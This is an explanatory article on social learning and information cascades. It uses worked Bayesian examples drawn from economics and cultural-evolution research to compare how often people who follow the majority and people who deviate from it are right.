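# Do conformists or deviants from the majority action make better decisions? Tests of social influence theories

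## What is being compared when followers are set against deviants?

People making a decision can often see what others have already chosen. A diner can see how full two restaurants are before picking one, a doctor knows which treatment her colleagues prescribe, and an investor can look up what other funds hold. Economists use the term "social learning" for the way people change their beliefs after watching others. Since the early 1990s, they have worked out in some detail when social learning leads a group to good choices and when it leads a whole crowd to the wrong choice even though each person reasons sensibly.

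In the closing paragraph of their survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021; published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2024) leave for future research the question of whether people who follow the majority make better decisions than those who don't. They are interested in the question mainly as a way to test theories. Models of social influence disagree about the answer, they point out, so a record of who chose well may help to show which model fits the people studied.

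It is hard to tell why people act alike just from observing that they do. The survey lists several possible reasons: they may have seen the same information independently, like to match others, fear punishment if they don't, gain directly from making the same choice (as drivers do from keeping to the same side of the road), or be learning from one another. Any of these can produce a crowd, but not all of them make its members likely to be right. For example, someone who copies the crowd to escape a penalty may know that the crowd is wrong.

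Even the part of the list that involves no copying at all can go a long way. Dubois (2026), in *The illusion of conformity*, simulated groups of animals in which each individual adjusted its willingness to explore by trial and error, keeping whatever small change raised its own payoff. Across 972 combinations of food supply, predation and group size, an average of about 95 percent of groups ended with all their members behaving alike. (The animals' payoffs did depend on one another, since an animal that stood out was more likely to attract a predator. What they did not do was imitate.)

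### Single choices and lasting habits

The majority action is the option that most of the people observed so far have chosen. A conformist is someone who chooses it, and a deviant is someone who chooses a different option. Both words describe only what a person did in one decision. They should not imply a motive if the aim is to find out what the motive was.

The same person can also conform in one decision and deviate in the next, so a single choice doesn't establish a habit. A habitual conformist sides with the majority across many decisions, while a habitual dissenter keeps departing from it. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) tested for this kind of habit by examining whether some people always prefer social information and others always prefer private information, even where the preferred source pays less. Comparing single choices can give a different result from comparing habitual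 conformists with habitual dissenters, even in the same data. Most departures from the majority might come from ordinary people who had an unusually good reason that day, and might turn out well, while the few people who depart from it every time do badly.

Biologists and anthropologists who study how culture spreads use "conformity" more strictly. Kunst and Mesoudi (2024), in *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, give the example of a society in which 60 percent of people eat with chopsticks. A newcomer who copies a random person has a 60 percent chance of taking up chopsticks, and a conformist in the strict sense has a higher chance. In their formula, if a share x of the population has a trait, the newcomer adopts it with probability x^f / (x^f + (1 − x)^f), where f measures the strength of conformity. The newcomer copies at random when f = 1, and raising f to 2 increases the chance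 of taking up chopsticks to about 69 percent.

The difference is small for one newcomer but large for a society, because random copying leaves the proportions of each trait unchanged, whereas disproportionate copying pushes the more common trait towards universal adoption. In *Conformists and Mavericks*, Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2007) say that the best-known conformity experiment in psychology does not establish conformity in this sense. In the 1950s Solomon Asch had actors give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line to see whether a real subject would repeat it. With fifteen actors and one subject, a strict conformist would have to repeat the error more than fifteen times in sixteen. Asch's subjects fell below the corresponding threshold at every group size. Efferson and colleagues don't conclude that the subjects were non-conformists, because what the subjects saw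 for themselves favoured the correct answer.

The looser sense is enough for comparing accuracy, since it requires only a record of which option each person chose and which option most others had chosen before. But according to *Dogs (Canis familiaris) stick to what they have learned*, social psychologists typically reserve the word for cases in which a person gives up her own information to go along with the majority. This condition matters here because a person whose own evidence already agrees with the majority gives up nothing by joining it, so her success isn't evidence that following is wise.

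### A guessing game with signals

Working out what each person gives up requires knowing what that person knew. Theorists represent this knowledge as a private signal, a piece of evidence about the right answer that only one person sees. Signal quality is the probability that the signal points to the right answer. Social information is what a person can observe of other people's choices, usually without the signals behind them.

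*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describe similar games in which people choose one after another, in a fixed order. Each person sees all earlier choices and at most one signal that nobody else sees. Players want only to be right, with no reward or penalty for following the others. Banerjee's players search for one winning asset among infinitely many, and some get no signal. The other paper's leading example has only two options and is easier to follow.

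Suppose A and B are initially equally likely to be the better option, and each person's signal is right two times in three. An A signal is then twice as likely if A is better as if B is better, so it doubles the odds in favour of A, and a B signal halves them.

The first person has only her own signal, so she follows it. Suppose she chooses A. The second person can infer that her signal was A. If his signal is also A, the odds for A are 4:1 and he chooses A. If his signal is B, the two signals cancel and he is indifferent. We assume that people follow their own signal in a tie, so he chooses B. Either way, his choice reveals his signal. Suppose he also chooses A.

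The third person now knows of two A signals, which put the odds at 4:1 in favour of A. If her own signal is B, the odds fall to 2:1, so she should still choose A. If it is A, the odds rise to 8:1 and she should also choose A. Her choice no longer depends on her signal, which is the definition of an information cascade. The fourth person can work this out, so he learns nothing from her choice and starts from the same 4:1 odds, as does everyone after him. Even after seeing ninety-nine people choose A, the hundredth person can infer only the first two signals from their choices.

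Cascades start quickly. When each signal has a two in three chance of being right, the first two people make the same choice five times in nine, which starts a cascade. If they choose differently, their signals cancel and the third person starts afresh, with the same odds for the next pair. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues gives the probability that a cascade settles on the better option as p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the probability that a signal is right. For p = 2/3 this is 0.8, so one cascade in five settles on the worse option.

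Suppose the third person deviates by acting on her B signal. She is right one time in three, but would have been right two times in three if she had followed the majority. Someone who deviates by accident, whatever the signal, is right only one time in five. Nobody who reasons correctly deviates once the cascade has begun, so every deviant at that point has made a mistake, and followers do better by construction.

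The gap in accuracy does not necessarily measure the mistake, though. The second person, who acts before any cascade, is right 80 percent of the time when he conforms and half the time when he deviates. He uses the same good rule in both cases, and his conforming choices do better only because two signals agreed when he made them.

The size of the penalty also depends on how people break ties. In the 1992 version by Bikhchandani and colleagues, a person facing a tie flips a coin. The second person's choice of A is then weaker evidence for A, because he might have had a B signal and chosen A by coin flip. In the same case, a third person with a B signal then faces odds of only 5:4 for A, so she is right four times in nine if she deviates. Following is still the better choice, but a researcher would need a lot of data to detect the difference. Banerjee has people follow their own signal in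 a tie, as in the worked case, and chose his tie rules to minimize herding.

In the simple game, no deviant has a good reason to break a cascade, because everyone's evidence is equally strong. To outweigh two A signals, a B signal would have to be right more than 80% of the time. An informative comparison therefore needs people whose evidence differs in strength, some of whom may know enough to justify going against the majority.

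### What counts as a better decision

"Better" can mean that a choice proved right, that it had the better odds when the person made it, or that it earned more. These often go together, but an example of Banerjee's shows how far apart the first two can be. A hundred people choose in turn between two restaurants. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 51 percent chance that restaurant A is the better one. Ninety-nine of them then get a signal for B, but the one person with a signal for A happens to choose first, and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, which leaves her with the initial 51 percent, so she goes to A as well. So does everyone else, although all the signals together make it practically certain that B is better. Had the second person gone to B, she would have been right, and by the odds available to her she would also have made the worse choice, if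 only by a hair. (She would have done the people behind her a large favour, too, by revealing her signal. None of the three meanings gives her credit for that.)

People struggle to judge the quality of a decision separately from its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the quality of the thinking behind a physician's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that carried an 8 percent risk of death. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died, though the decision and the facts behind it were the same. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 online participants, found the same bias.

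Results can still be useful for grading decisions. Baron and Hershey accept that they are informative when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, and that a run of similar cases can reveal probabilities that a single case can't, much as repeated draws from an unfamiliar deck reveal its share of red cards. Someone comparing conformists with deviants usually doesn't know what they knew. One deviant's success is very weak evidence, but the success rate of a thousand deviants who faced similar situations is an estimate of the odds they faced.

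But the odds in the data can differ from the odds in the theory. The 2:1 in the worked case assumes that the first two people read their signals correctly and acted on them. If each of them, independently, picked the better option only 55 percent of the time through carelessness, their two A's would be weak evidence, and a third person with a B signal should choose B, at odds of about 4:3. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, therefore calls an action empirically optimal if it had the higher success rate given how the other participants actually behaved, and applies that standard to pooled data from 13 experiments with guessing games. By this measure, a person who departs from textbook reasoning because the people ahead of her are unreliable has not made a mistake.

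Earnings also reflect luck and stakes. Players in the experiment by Efferson and colleagues chose repeatedly between two technologies whose payoffs varied at random around averages of 30 and 38, with a standard deviation of about 12. A single draw from the worse technology therefore beats one from the better technology about a third of the time. Over a short run, a player can choose the better technology more often than a neighbour and still earn less.

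Stakes matter because some mistakes lose more than others. In the worked case with a prize of 1, the third person who ignores the crowd loses a third of the prize on average. Under the coin-flip rule she loses a ninth. A simple count of errors would not show this difference. When the options pay different amounts, the ranking of followers and deviants can reverse. Suppose A is right 80 percent of the time and pays 1 when it is, while B is right 20 percent of the time and pays 5. A person who bets on B is wrong four times out of five but averages 1.0 per bet, against 0.8 for a person who follows the majority and bets on A.

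## Who should be right more often if everyone reasons correctly?

In the simple guessing game nobody had a good reason to break a cascade, because all the signals were equally strong. Suppose instead that half the people hold weak signals, which are right 60 percent of the time, and half hold strong ones, which are right 90 percent of the time. Each person knows how good her own signal is. (Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2008), in *Fragility of Information Cascades*, built an experiment on a similar split, in which well-informed players watched poorly informed ones choose.)

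As before, a person starts from the odds implied by the earlier choices and multiplies them by the weight of her own signal, which is Bayes' rule. Bikhchandani and colleagues write the same thing in logarithms, so that the two pieces of evidence add up and a person chooses by the sign of the sum. If the majority is right with probability m, and a person's signal points the other way with quality q, the odds for the majority come to

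m / (1 − m) × (1 − q) / q

which is below 1 exactly when q is greater than m. So a person should go against the majority only if her signal is more reliable than the majority is.

### Weak and strong signals

If a majority is right 80 percent of the time, like the cascade in the earlier worked case, someone with a weak contrary signal faces odds of about 2.7:1 in favour of the majority and follows it. Someone with a strong contrary signal faces odds of 9:4 against the majority and deviates.

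This count of 2,000 such decisions assumes that the new signals err independently of the majority. The majority is right in 1,600 of the decisions. Half of the people making those decisions hold strong signals, and a tenth of the strong signals are wrong, so 80 people deviate and make a mistake. In the other 400 decisions the majority is wrong, 200 people hold strong signals, and 180 of them deviate and get it right. In total, 180 of the 260 deviants (69 percent) and 1,520 of the 1,740 conformists (87 percent) are right.

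If the majority is right only 65 percent of the time, the same people should still deviate, since 65 lies between 60 and 90. But now 315 deviants are right and 65 are wrong, a success rate of 83 percent, compared with 76 percent for conformists. This reverses the earlier ranking, even though everyone reasons correctly in both cases.

Deviants oppose a majority that is usually right, which lowers their chance of being right. But only people with strong signals deviate, which raises that chance, while people with weak signals join the majority whichever action their signals support. The disadvantage of opposing the majority shrinks as the majority becomes less reliable, and the two groups are right equally often when the majority is right just under 70 percent of the time.

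It would be natural to guess that deviants do better and better as the majority gets worse. They don't, because below 60 percent the holders of weak signals start to deviate as well:

| Majority is right | Who deviates | Deviants right | Conformists right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | anyone with a contrary signal | 71% | 79% |
| 65% | only those with strong contrary signals | 83% | 76% |
| 80% | only those with strong contrary signals | 69% | 87% |
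| 95% | nobody | – | 95% |

Even if everyone reasons correctly, either conformists or deviants could be right more often, depending on how reliable the majority is and how good the signals are.

The reversal in the second row also comes from combining people with strong signals and people with weak ones. Among those with strong signals, conformists are right 94 percent of the time and deviants 83 percent, because the conformists have two pieces of evidence that agree. Deviants are right more often overall only because everyone with a weak signal, who is right 65 percent of the time, counts as a conformist. A group's higher score also doesn't give anyone in the other group a reason to switch. In the third row, the deviants trail the conformists by 18 points, but if they had followed the majority, they would have been right 31 percent of the time instead of 69.

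### At least half right

Correct reasoning does guarantee that conformists and deviants are each right at least half the time on average. With two options and the same prize for either, a person chooses the one she thinks more likely to be correct, so her chance of being right, given everything she knows, is at least one half. The same minimum then holds for the average across all deviants and across all conformists. The deviants in the example can come close to it. When the majority is right just under 90 percent of the time, a strong contrary signal only just outweighs the majority's choice, so deviants are right barely more than half the time.

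The 50% minimum chance of being right depends on having only two options, with equal prizes. With ten options, the best guess could have as little as a 10% chance.

Researchers have to classify people as conformists or deviants by what those people could see when they chose, a requirement that is easy to overlook. Suppose a researcher labels everyone who chose against the eventual majority as a deviant. In the simple game with signals that are right two times in three, a first mover whose choice turns out to be the opposite of the later cascade is right only one time in five. She used her own signal properly, and it was the only information she had. The score is low because the researcher classified her using later choices that she couldn't have seen.

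The floor also applies to averages over many separate decisions. In Banerjee's restaurant story, the ninety-nine followers are all wrong together, so their choices count as closer to one observation than to ninety-nine.

### When someone breaks a herd

Suppose that several people have chosen A, one after another, and the next person chooses B. He took all the A's into account and still thought B was the better choice. An observer who has seen the same choices and has no signal of her own should therefore think so too. She doesn't know what his signal was, but any signal that could have led him to choose B would have made B at least as likely as A to be the better choice. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) calls this the overturning principle. *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful* (Eyster and Rabin, 2013) gives a more general version, in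 which people choose one at a time and see all the earlier choices, and a person without a signal should copy whoever chose last.

In the population with weak and strong signals, for example, suppose the first person chooses A. An observer doesn't know whether his signal was weak or strong, but the average first mover is right 75 percent of the time, so the odds for A are 3:1. The second person also chooses A. Only a strong B signal would have led him to choose B, so he had a 95 percent chance of choosing A if A is better and a 55 percent chance if B is better. The odds for A rise to about 5.2:1. Then the third person chooses B. He must have a strong B signal, which is worth 9:1, so the odds become about 1.7:1 in favour of B. B is now right with a probability of 63 percent, although two of the three people chose A. Even a fourth person with a weak A signal should choose B.

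A longer run of A's makes choosing B harder to justify. After three A's, the odds for A are just under 9:1. If the fourth person chooses B, B becomes more likely than A, but only with a probability of 50.1 percent. After four A's, even a strong signal for B is not enough to justify choosing it. A cascade has begun, and a B can only be a slip or a sign that the observer has misunderstood the situation.

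If signals can be arbitrarily strong, the swing in beliefs after a deviation does not shrink as the herd grows. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, a set of Ohio State University lecture notes on Smith and Sørensen's paper, gives an example in which signals can leave people with any private probability between 0 and 1, though extreme ones are rare. With equal stakes on both sides, each follower adds 2 to the odds for the herd's choice, which go from 1:1 to 3:1, 5:1 and so on, reaching 101:1 after fifty followers. A single deviant then turns them into 2:1 against. Breaking the herd at that stage takes a very strong signal, and the chance of getting one is about 1 in 51 if the herd is wrong but only about 1 in 10,400 if it is right.

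The deviant's authority is fragile. Suppose that one person in a hundred always takes the deviant action, whatever the evidence. An observer who knows this should conclude that a surprising deviation probably came from such a person, and after fifty followers and one deviant the odds still favour the herd by about 35:1. The lecture notes make the general point that if some people act without regard to evidence, observers should attribute extremely unlikely actions to them. So the overturning principle holds only as far as observers can be confident that the deviant reasoned well and didn't simply make a mistake.

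A deviant might also have wanted something different from the majority. Smith and Sørensen allow for people whose preferences differ, and the lecture notes illustrate this with a Texas highway on which 70 percent of drivers are going to Houston and 30 percent to Dallas. In one state of the world, the high road is best for Houston and the low road for Dallas. In the other state, the reverse is true. Once drivers have learned the state, the majority takes one road, the minority takes the other, and everyone is right. But beliefs can also get stuck at a point where the mix of traffic would be the same in either state. Both groups then learn nothing from past choices and go back to relying on their private signals. Smith and Sørensen call this confounded learning.

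### Following the minority

To apply the overturning principle, an observer has to know who chose last, and often she can't. A shopper, for example, may see that one product outsells another but not the order of the purchases. Callander and Hörner (2009), in *The wisdom of the minority*, show that a person who sees only the totals may do best to ignore her own information and choose the less popular option. This can happen when some people are much better informed than others, as long as the well informed are not too common.

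For example, suppose that one person in ten knows the right answer and the other nine know nothing. Each sees how many people have chosen each option so far, but not in what order, and an uninformed person who sees a tie tosses a coin. An uninformed second person copies the first, who might know the answer and is therefore right 55 percent of the time. Later uninformed people also copy if everyone before them has made the same choice. So the first person to depart from the opening choice must know the answer.

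Now an uninformed fourth person sees two choices of A and one of B. There are three ways this could have come about:

- A, then A, then B. The third person broke away, so B is right. The chance of this order, given the totals, is 47 percent.
- A, then B, then A. The second person broke away, so B is right, and the third saw a tie and tossed a coin. The chance is 24 percent.
- B, then A, then A. The second person broke away to A, so A is right. The chance is 29 percent.

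The minority is therefore right 71 percent of the time, and the fourth person should choose B. If she could see the order, she would know the answer for certain. If a share s of the population knows the answer, the odds that the minority is right in this position are 3(1 − s) to (1 + s), so she should follow the majority once s exceeds one half. Callander and Hörner find other situations in which even a lone dissenter is more likely to be right, although most people are well informed.

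Eyster and Rabin explain the result with an example in which four diners are in one restaurant and one is in another. The lone diner is more likely to be a well-informed local than a tourist who knows nothing. But in *Wise crowds or wise minorities?*, Brunner and Goeree (2009) found that laboratory participants who saw only how many people had chosen each option still tended to follow the majority.

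In this case, conformists are right more often than deviants, even though going against the majority is the best policy for nearly everyone. Every uninformed fourth person deviates, as she should, so the only people who still choose A are those who know that A is right. These conformists, about 3 percent of the people in that position, are never wrong, while the deviants are right 73 percent of the time.

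Whether a person should trust a split crowd also depends on how far back she can see. In *Informative Imitation* (Antić and Pei, 2026), each person sees how many of the last few people took a risky action, but nothing earlier. People with low costs always take the action, while people with high costs want to take it only if it is good enough. A fraction of the population knows whether it is. Antić and Pei prove that in their basic model, uninformed people with high costs never join a majority that isn't unanimous. If they joined when nine of the last ten people had taken the action, they would also join when all ten had, and then a run of people taking a good action would never end. So the one refusal would reveal that the action is bad, and they would regret joining.

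Uninformed people with high costs may still join a unanimous run, and this can make such runs better evidence. Suppose each person sees the last five choices, half the people have low costs and a fifth know the answer. If the uninformed with high costs never join, five adoptions in a row multiply the odds that the action is good by about 2.5. If they always join, the factor is 7.2, because runs on a good action then last forever, while a run on a bad one ends when it reaches someone with a high cost who knows the action is bad. Unlike followers in a cascade, these uninformed followers make the crowd more trustworthy, because they keep a run going long enough for informed people to test it.

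### Subtracting what others have already counted

People who seem independent may have got some of their evidence from the same source. Anti-imitation means moving away from some observed choices to correct for evidence already counted through other people's choices. Eyster and Rabin show that correct reasoning requires anti-imitation in most patterns of observation other than the one in which people choose one at a time and each sees all earlier choices.

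The smallest pattern that requires it has four people. Ann chooses first. Ben and Carla each see Ann's choice but not each other's, and Dan sees all three. Eyster and Rabin call this a "shield", after the shape of the diagram. Suppose the four have the weak and strong signals from before, and Ben and Carla both choose A. If Ann also chose A, her choice gives odds of 3:1 for A. Ben's and Carla's choices give about 1.7:1 each, because only a strong contrary signal would have led them to choose differently. Multiplied together, these make the odds for A about 9:1, or 90 percent.

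If Ann chose B, her choice counts 3:1 against A. But Ben and Carla would then have chosen A only if they had strong signals, worth 9:1 each. The combined odds are 27:1 in favour of A, a probability of 96 percent. Dan should therefore be more confident in A when Ann chose B and the other two chose A than if all three had chosen A.

Dan still sides with the majority in both cases. When people see only which of two options others took, reason correctly, and want the same thing, a unanimous crowd in this pattern is never evidence against the option it chose, though it can be weaker evidence for that option than it seems.

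Things are different if people can see how confident the others are. Suppose Ann, a restaurant critic, thinks a café is good with probability 5/6, or odds of 5:1. Ben and Carla have both read her review, but each puts the odds at only 2:1, so each must have had a private experience that pointed the other way, at 5:2 against. Dan, who sees all three opinions, should combine Ann's evidence with the two bad experiences: 5 × 2/5 × 2/5 is 4/5, so the odds are 5:4 that the café is not good. He can get the same result faster by multiplying Ben's odds by Carla's and dividing by Ann's, so that her review is counted only once. Dan should therefore conclude that the café probably isn't good, even though all three people he observed think it probably is.

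Perfect agreement can have the same effect. In another of Eyster and Rabin's examples, three people choose at once, and then three more choose after seeing the first three. All six say they are 60 percent confident. But three independent opinions of 60 percent should have made each person in the second group 77 percent confident, unless her own signal was bad. Someone who sees all six should therefore infer three mildly good signals and three bad ones that outweigh them, and put the probability at about 23 percent.

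These reversals require observers to read exact degrees of confidence and know who saw whom, which is demanding, but the underlying limit on imitation is more general. Eyster and Rabin prove that in settings where observers can recover all the relevant evidence, a person who never anti-imitates should not imitate both of two predecessors who drew on the same earlier choice. When people choose in single file, this means copying only the latest person, who has already taken all the others into account.

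Their medical example shows how little evidence a long line of followers can provide. Good medicines cure 20 percent of patients and bad ones 10 percent, and doctors see what earlier doctors prescribed but not how the patients fared. The first doctor to stay with a new medicine must have seen a recovery, which doubles the odds that it is good. Each failure after that multiplies the odds by 8/9, so it takes six failures to cancel one recovery. Later doctors try the medicine because the first one did, and it is rational for them to continue even after five failures, so their continuing for a few patients gives no information about whether it is good. In one version, a doctor who sees that the first user and 31 others all stayed with the medicine should still drop it if her own first six patients fail to recover.

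## Who should be right more often if people are biased or have other motives?

The population with weak signals (right 60 percent of the time) and strong signals (right 90 percent) can also show what happens when people reason badly or want something besides being right. When everyone reasoned correctly and the majority was right 80 percent of the time, deviants were right 69 percent of the time and conformists 87 percent.

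### Trusting one's own signal too much

Suppose people overweight their own signals, so that they deviate even when a contrary signal is weak. In 2,000 decisions, the 260 people with strong contrary signals still deviate, and 180 of them are right. But 440 people with weak contrary signals now deviate too, and only 120 of them are right. Deviants are therefore right 43 percent of the time (300 of 700), compared with 92 percent for conformists (1,200 of 1,300).

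The conformists' score rises because everyone who still conforms has a signal that agrees with the majority. But the accuracy of the population as a whole falls from 85 percent to 75 percent, which is what people would achieve if they couldn't see each other.

If the majority is right 80 percent of the time, its choice is worth odds of 4:1. A weak signal is worth only 3:2, so the bias has to be large, with a person giving her signal about 3.4 times its proper weight, before she goes against the majority. If the majority is right 65 percent of the time, a little more than one and a half times is enough. Mild overweighting therefore changes decisions mainly when the majority's choice is only slightly stronger evidence than the signal. In the 65 percent case, deviants are right 83 percent of the time and conformists 76 percent if people reason correctly. With overweighting, deviants are right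 62 percent of the time and conformists 85 percent.

People might overweight their signals because they think the signals are better than they are. They might also infer too little from other people's choices, an error that Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, call "cursedness", after the winner's curse in auctions. Eyster and Rabin think cursedness is the likelier cause in laboratory games, where a signal is usually a draw from an urn, because they know of no evidence that people think their own draws are better than other people's. The two explanations make different predictions about the first person to choose, who has nobody to watch. If she can state how sure she is, overconfidence should distort her answer but cursedness should not.

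### Counting the same evidence many times

Redundancy neglect usually pushes people towards the crowd. Suppose eight people have all chosen A because they heard the same tip, and such tips are right 6 times in 11. The odds for A are 6:5, however many people act on the tip. An observer who treats the eight choices as independent multiplies eight odds of 6:5 together and gets about 4.3:1, or roughly an 80 percent chance that A is right.

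Even a weak contrary signal is enough reason to go against this crowd. But if people treat the crowd as right 80 percent of the time, only those with strong contrary signals go against it. In 2,200 decisions, deviants are then right 88 percent of the time (450 of 510) and conformists 67 percent (1,140 of 1,690). If people had reasoned correctly, deviants would have been right 71 percent of the time and conformists 78 percent.

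The deviants' average accuracy rises only because 540 people with weak contrary signals now conform. The remaining deviants would have deviated anyway, and they choose no better than before. The 540 who switched are right 44 percent of the time, but would have been right 56 percent of the time if they had trusted their own signals. This loss is hard to see in the conformists' overall accuracy of 67 percent, because most conformists had signals that agreed with the crowd.

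Eyster and Rabin trace this error to naive herders, who understand that other people act on private signals but forget that those people were also watching the people ahead of them. Suppose each person announces exactly how confident she is. The second person makes no mistake, since the first had nobody to watch. The third treats the first two announcements as independent, although the second already includes the first, so she counts the first signal twice. The fourth person counts it four times and the tenth counts it 256 times, which gives it as much influence as all the other signals combined.

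In Eyster and Rabin's simulations, signals ranged from worthless to almost conclusive, and people announced exact beliefs. Rational people in this setting always learn the truth eventually. Naive herders became certain of the wrong answer about 11 percent of the time. By the tenth person, 11 percent of naive herders gave the right answer a chance of 5 percent or less, compared with 0.2 percent of rational people. (The proof that naive beliefs always end in certainty, right or wrong, had a gap, which Sánchez Peña (2026) repaired in a comment on the paper without changing the result.)

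Correct reasoning limits how often people are confidently wrong. If two answers start out equally likely, a person who reasons correctly will become 99 percent sure of the wrong one at most one time in 99, whatever she has seen. Naive herders can be confidently wrong so often that they would do better to ignore what others do. If the loss is the fourth power of the error, someone who always answers "50 percent" loses 1/16, while naive herders in the simulated case lose about 1/9 in the long run.

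If naive herders stay between 90 and 99 percent sure of an answer for long enough, the answer is probably wrong. Their double counting should have made them nearly certain, so their own signals must have kept counting against that answer.

None of this shows in the choices people make in the simple guessing game. Once two people have chosen A, a rational third person and a naive third person both choose A. Later naive people grow more and more certain, but they choose the same restaurant as rational people would. *Naive Herding* (Eyster and Rabin, 2008) points out that the error also does no harm when each person sees only the one immediately ahead, because nobody can then count an earlier signal twice. Double counting returns when each person can see the two people ahead.

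Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Aislinn Bohren in which some people watch others and some don't, and nobody can tell who does. If people estimate the share of watchers roughly correctly, the watchers end up choosing correctly. If they greatly underestimate it, they may become sure of the wrong answer. If they greatly overestimate it, they dismiss long runs of agreement as copying, and their beliefs never settle.

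Mercury may be an example from medicine. It was the leading treatment for syphilis from the 16th century to the early 20th, despite its horrible and sometimes lethal side effects. Doctors in military hospitals, who kept the best statistics of their day, observed that patients with little or no treatment fared better. Eyster and Rabin suggest that doctors took their predecessors' habits as evidence without allowing for how much of it was imitation. They concede that it is remarkably hard, even now, to prove that mercury was a bad idea on balance. To avoid such an error, doctors would have had to discount for imitation. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) call it unrealistic to expect people to do this fully when all their neighbours pick the same restaurant, stock or drug.

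### Slips

People also make random mistakes. In the earlier example, the majority is right 80 percent of the time. If everyone reasons correctly but one person in ten then picks the option she didn't intend, conformists' accuracy falls only from 87 percent to 86, while deviants' accuracy falls from 69 percent to 45.

The slips lower the deviants' score more than the conformists' because there were 1,740 intended conformists and only 260 intended deviants. They turn 174 intended conformists into deviants, most of whom would otherwise have been right. A low score for deviants is therefore poor evidence of overconfidence, since carelessness can produce it too.

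In practice people probably slip less often when a slip costs more. Economists call the standard version of this idea quantal response, and Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007), in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, apply it to the guessing game. If a person believes that A is right with probability π, she chooses A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(λ(1 − 2π)))

where λ measures how carefully she responds to the odds. At λ = 0 she tosses a coin, and as λ grows she approaches perfect reasoning. With λ = 5 in the two-quality population, about 9 percent of those with weak contrary signals desert the majority by mistake, but fewer than 1 percent of those with strong signals in its favour. Deviants are right 59 percent of the time, and conformists still 87 percent.

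People are less likely to make a mistake when the evidence against it is stronger. A person is therefore more likely to break a run of A's if her signal was B, and observers who allow for error learn something from every choice, including choices that follow the crowd. Goeree and colleagues prove that beliefs in this model converge on the truth. Late deviants look worse as beliefs improve, because every deviation is a mistake once the crowd's choices provide evidence stronger than 9:1.

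### A price on standing out

So far we have assumed that people want only to be right. Suppose instead that a correct choice is worth 1 to a person, but deviating carries a penalty of k, either because others punish it or because the person dislikes being different. They then deviate only if their chance of being right by doing so exceeds (1 + k)/2. With correct reasoning and no penalty, deviants and conformists are each right at least half the time. A penalty of 0.2 raises that minimum to 60 percent for deviants and lowers it to 40 percent for conformists.

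With this penalty, people in the crowd with the shared tip conform if their contrary signal is weak, because they would gain only 0.11 by deviating, and deviate if it is strong, because they would gain 0.76. Deviants are right 88 percent of the time and conformists 67 percent, the same as under redundancy neglect. The 540 people who gave up a weak contrary signal are again right 44 percent of the time, but this time they know they are probably wrong.

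A desire to stand out has the opposite effect. If deviating earned a bonus worth half the prize, people with weak contrary signals would go against a majority that is right 80 percent of the time. Deviants would then be right 43 percent of the time and conformists 92 percent. These are the same scores as when people overweight their own signals, so a bias and a motive can produce identical results.

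Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that new evidence can easily overturn cascades because their members are never very sure, whereas sanctions and a dislike of nonconformity make behaviour much more stable. Suppose a crowd's choices put the odds for A at 4:1, and each private or public signal is right two times in three. One public signal for B lowers the odds to 2:1. The next person with a private signal for B then faces a tie and follows her own signal. If deviating carries a penalty of half the prize, she needs odds of more than 3:1 for B, so it takes three public signals for B, plus her own, to persuade her.

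### Reputation

An employer who is trying to work out who is good at the job may also penalize people for standing out. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argue that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own valuable information. Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains in *Reputational Herding* that this argument depends on the assumption that smart managers tend to receive the same signals. Smart managers can all be wrong at the same time because some of what determines an investment's value is unpredictable.

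Suppose half of all managers are smart and half are not, and nobody knows who is which, including the managers. The smart ones all see the same signal, which is right 80 percent of the time. Each of the others gets the equivalent of a coin toss. An employer watches two managers choose in turn, assumes that each followed his own signal, and later learns which option was right. The employer should then give these chances that the second manager is smart:

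| Second manager | Proved right | Proved wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the first | 65% | 46% |
| Disagreed with the first | 53% | 13% |

Being wrong does little harm to the second manager's reputation if the first manager was wrong too, but a lot if he was wrong alone. He also gets less credit for being right alone than for being right together, because disagreement shows that at least one of the two isn't smart. Suppose the first manager chose A and the second has a signal favoring B. The signals cancel, so each option is equally likely to be right. Copying leaves the second manager with an average reputation of 56 percent, compared with 33 percent for deviating. He would have to be about 88 percent sure of B for deviating to be better for his career.

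An employer who understands this will stop giving the manager credit for agreeing. But the manager still has no reason to disagree, as long as the employer takes disagreement to mean that he saw a different signal. This kind of concern for reputation affects accuracy in the same way as a taste for conformity. The few who deviate have excellent reasons, and the conformists include people who have kept good evidence to themselves.

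Other rewards make people exaggerate their differences instead. Suppose ten forecasters compete for one prize, shared equally among those who are right. Nine have chosen A, which is right 80 percent of the time; B is right the rest of the time. The tenth can expect 8 percent of the prize if he chooses A and 20 percent if he chooses B, so he chooses B, even though he will be wrong four times out of five. B gives him the larger expected share whenever its chance of being right is greater than one in eleven.

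Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen show in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006) that forecasters in a winner-take-all contest spread out too much in this way. The distortion is subtler for numerical forecasts. A forecaster who expects growth of 3 percent when the consensus is 2 might announce 3.5. The extra half point makes his forecast less accurate on average, but his choice to go above the consensus is still informative.

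### When copiers and learners earn the same

Another approach is to work out which habits would survive in the long run. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers considered a population in which some people make the effort to work things out for themselves and others copy someone at random, with no effort. The environment sometimes changes, and old behaviour then stops working.

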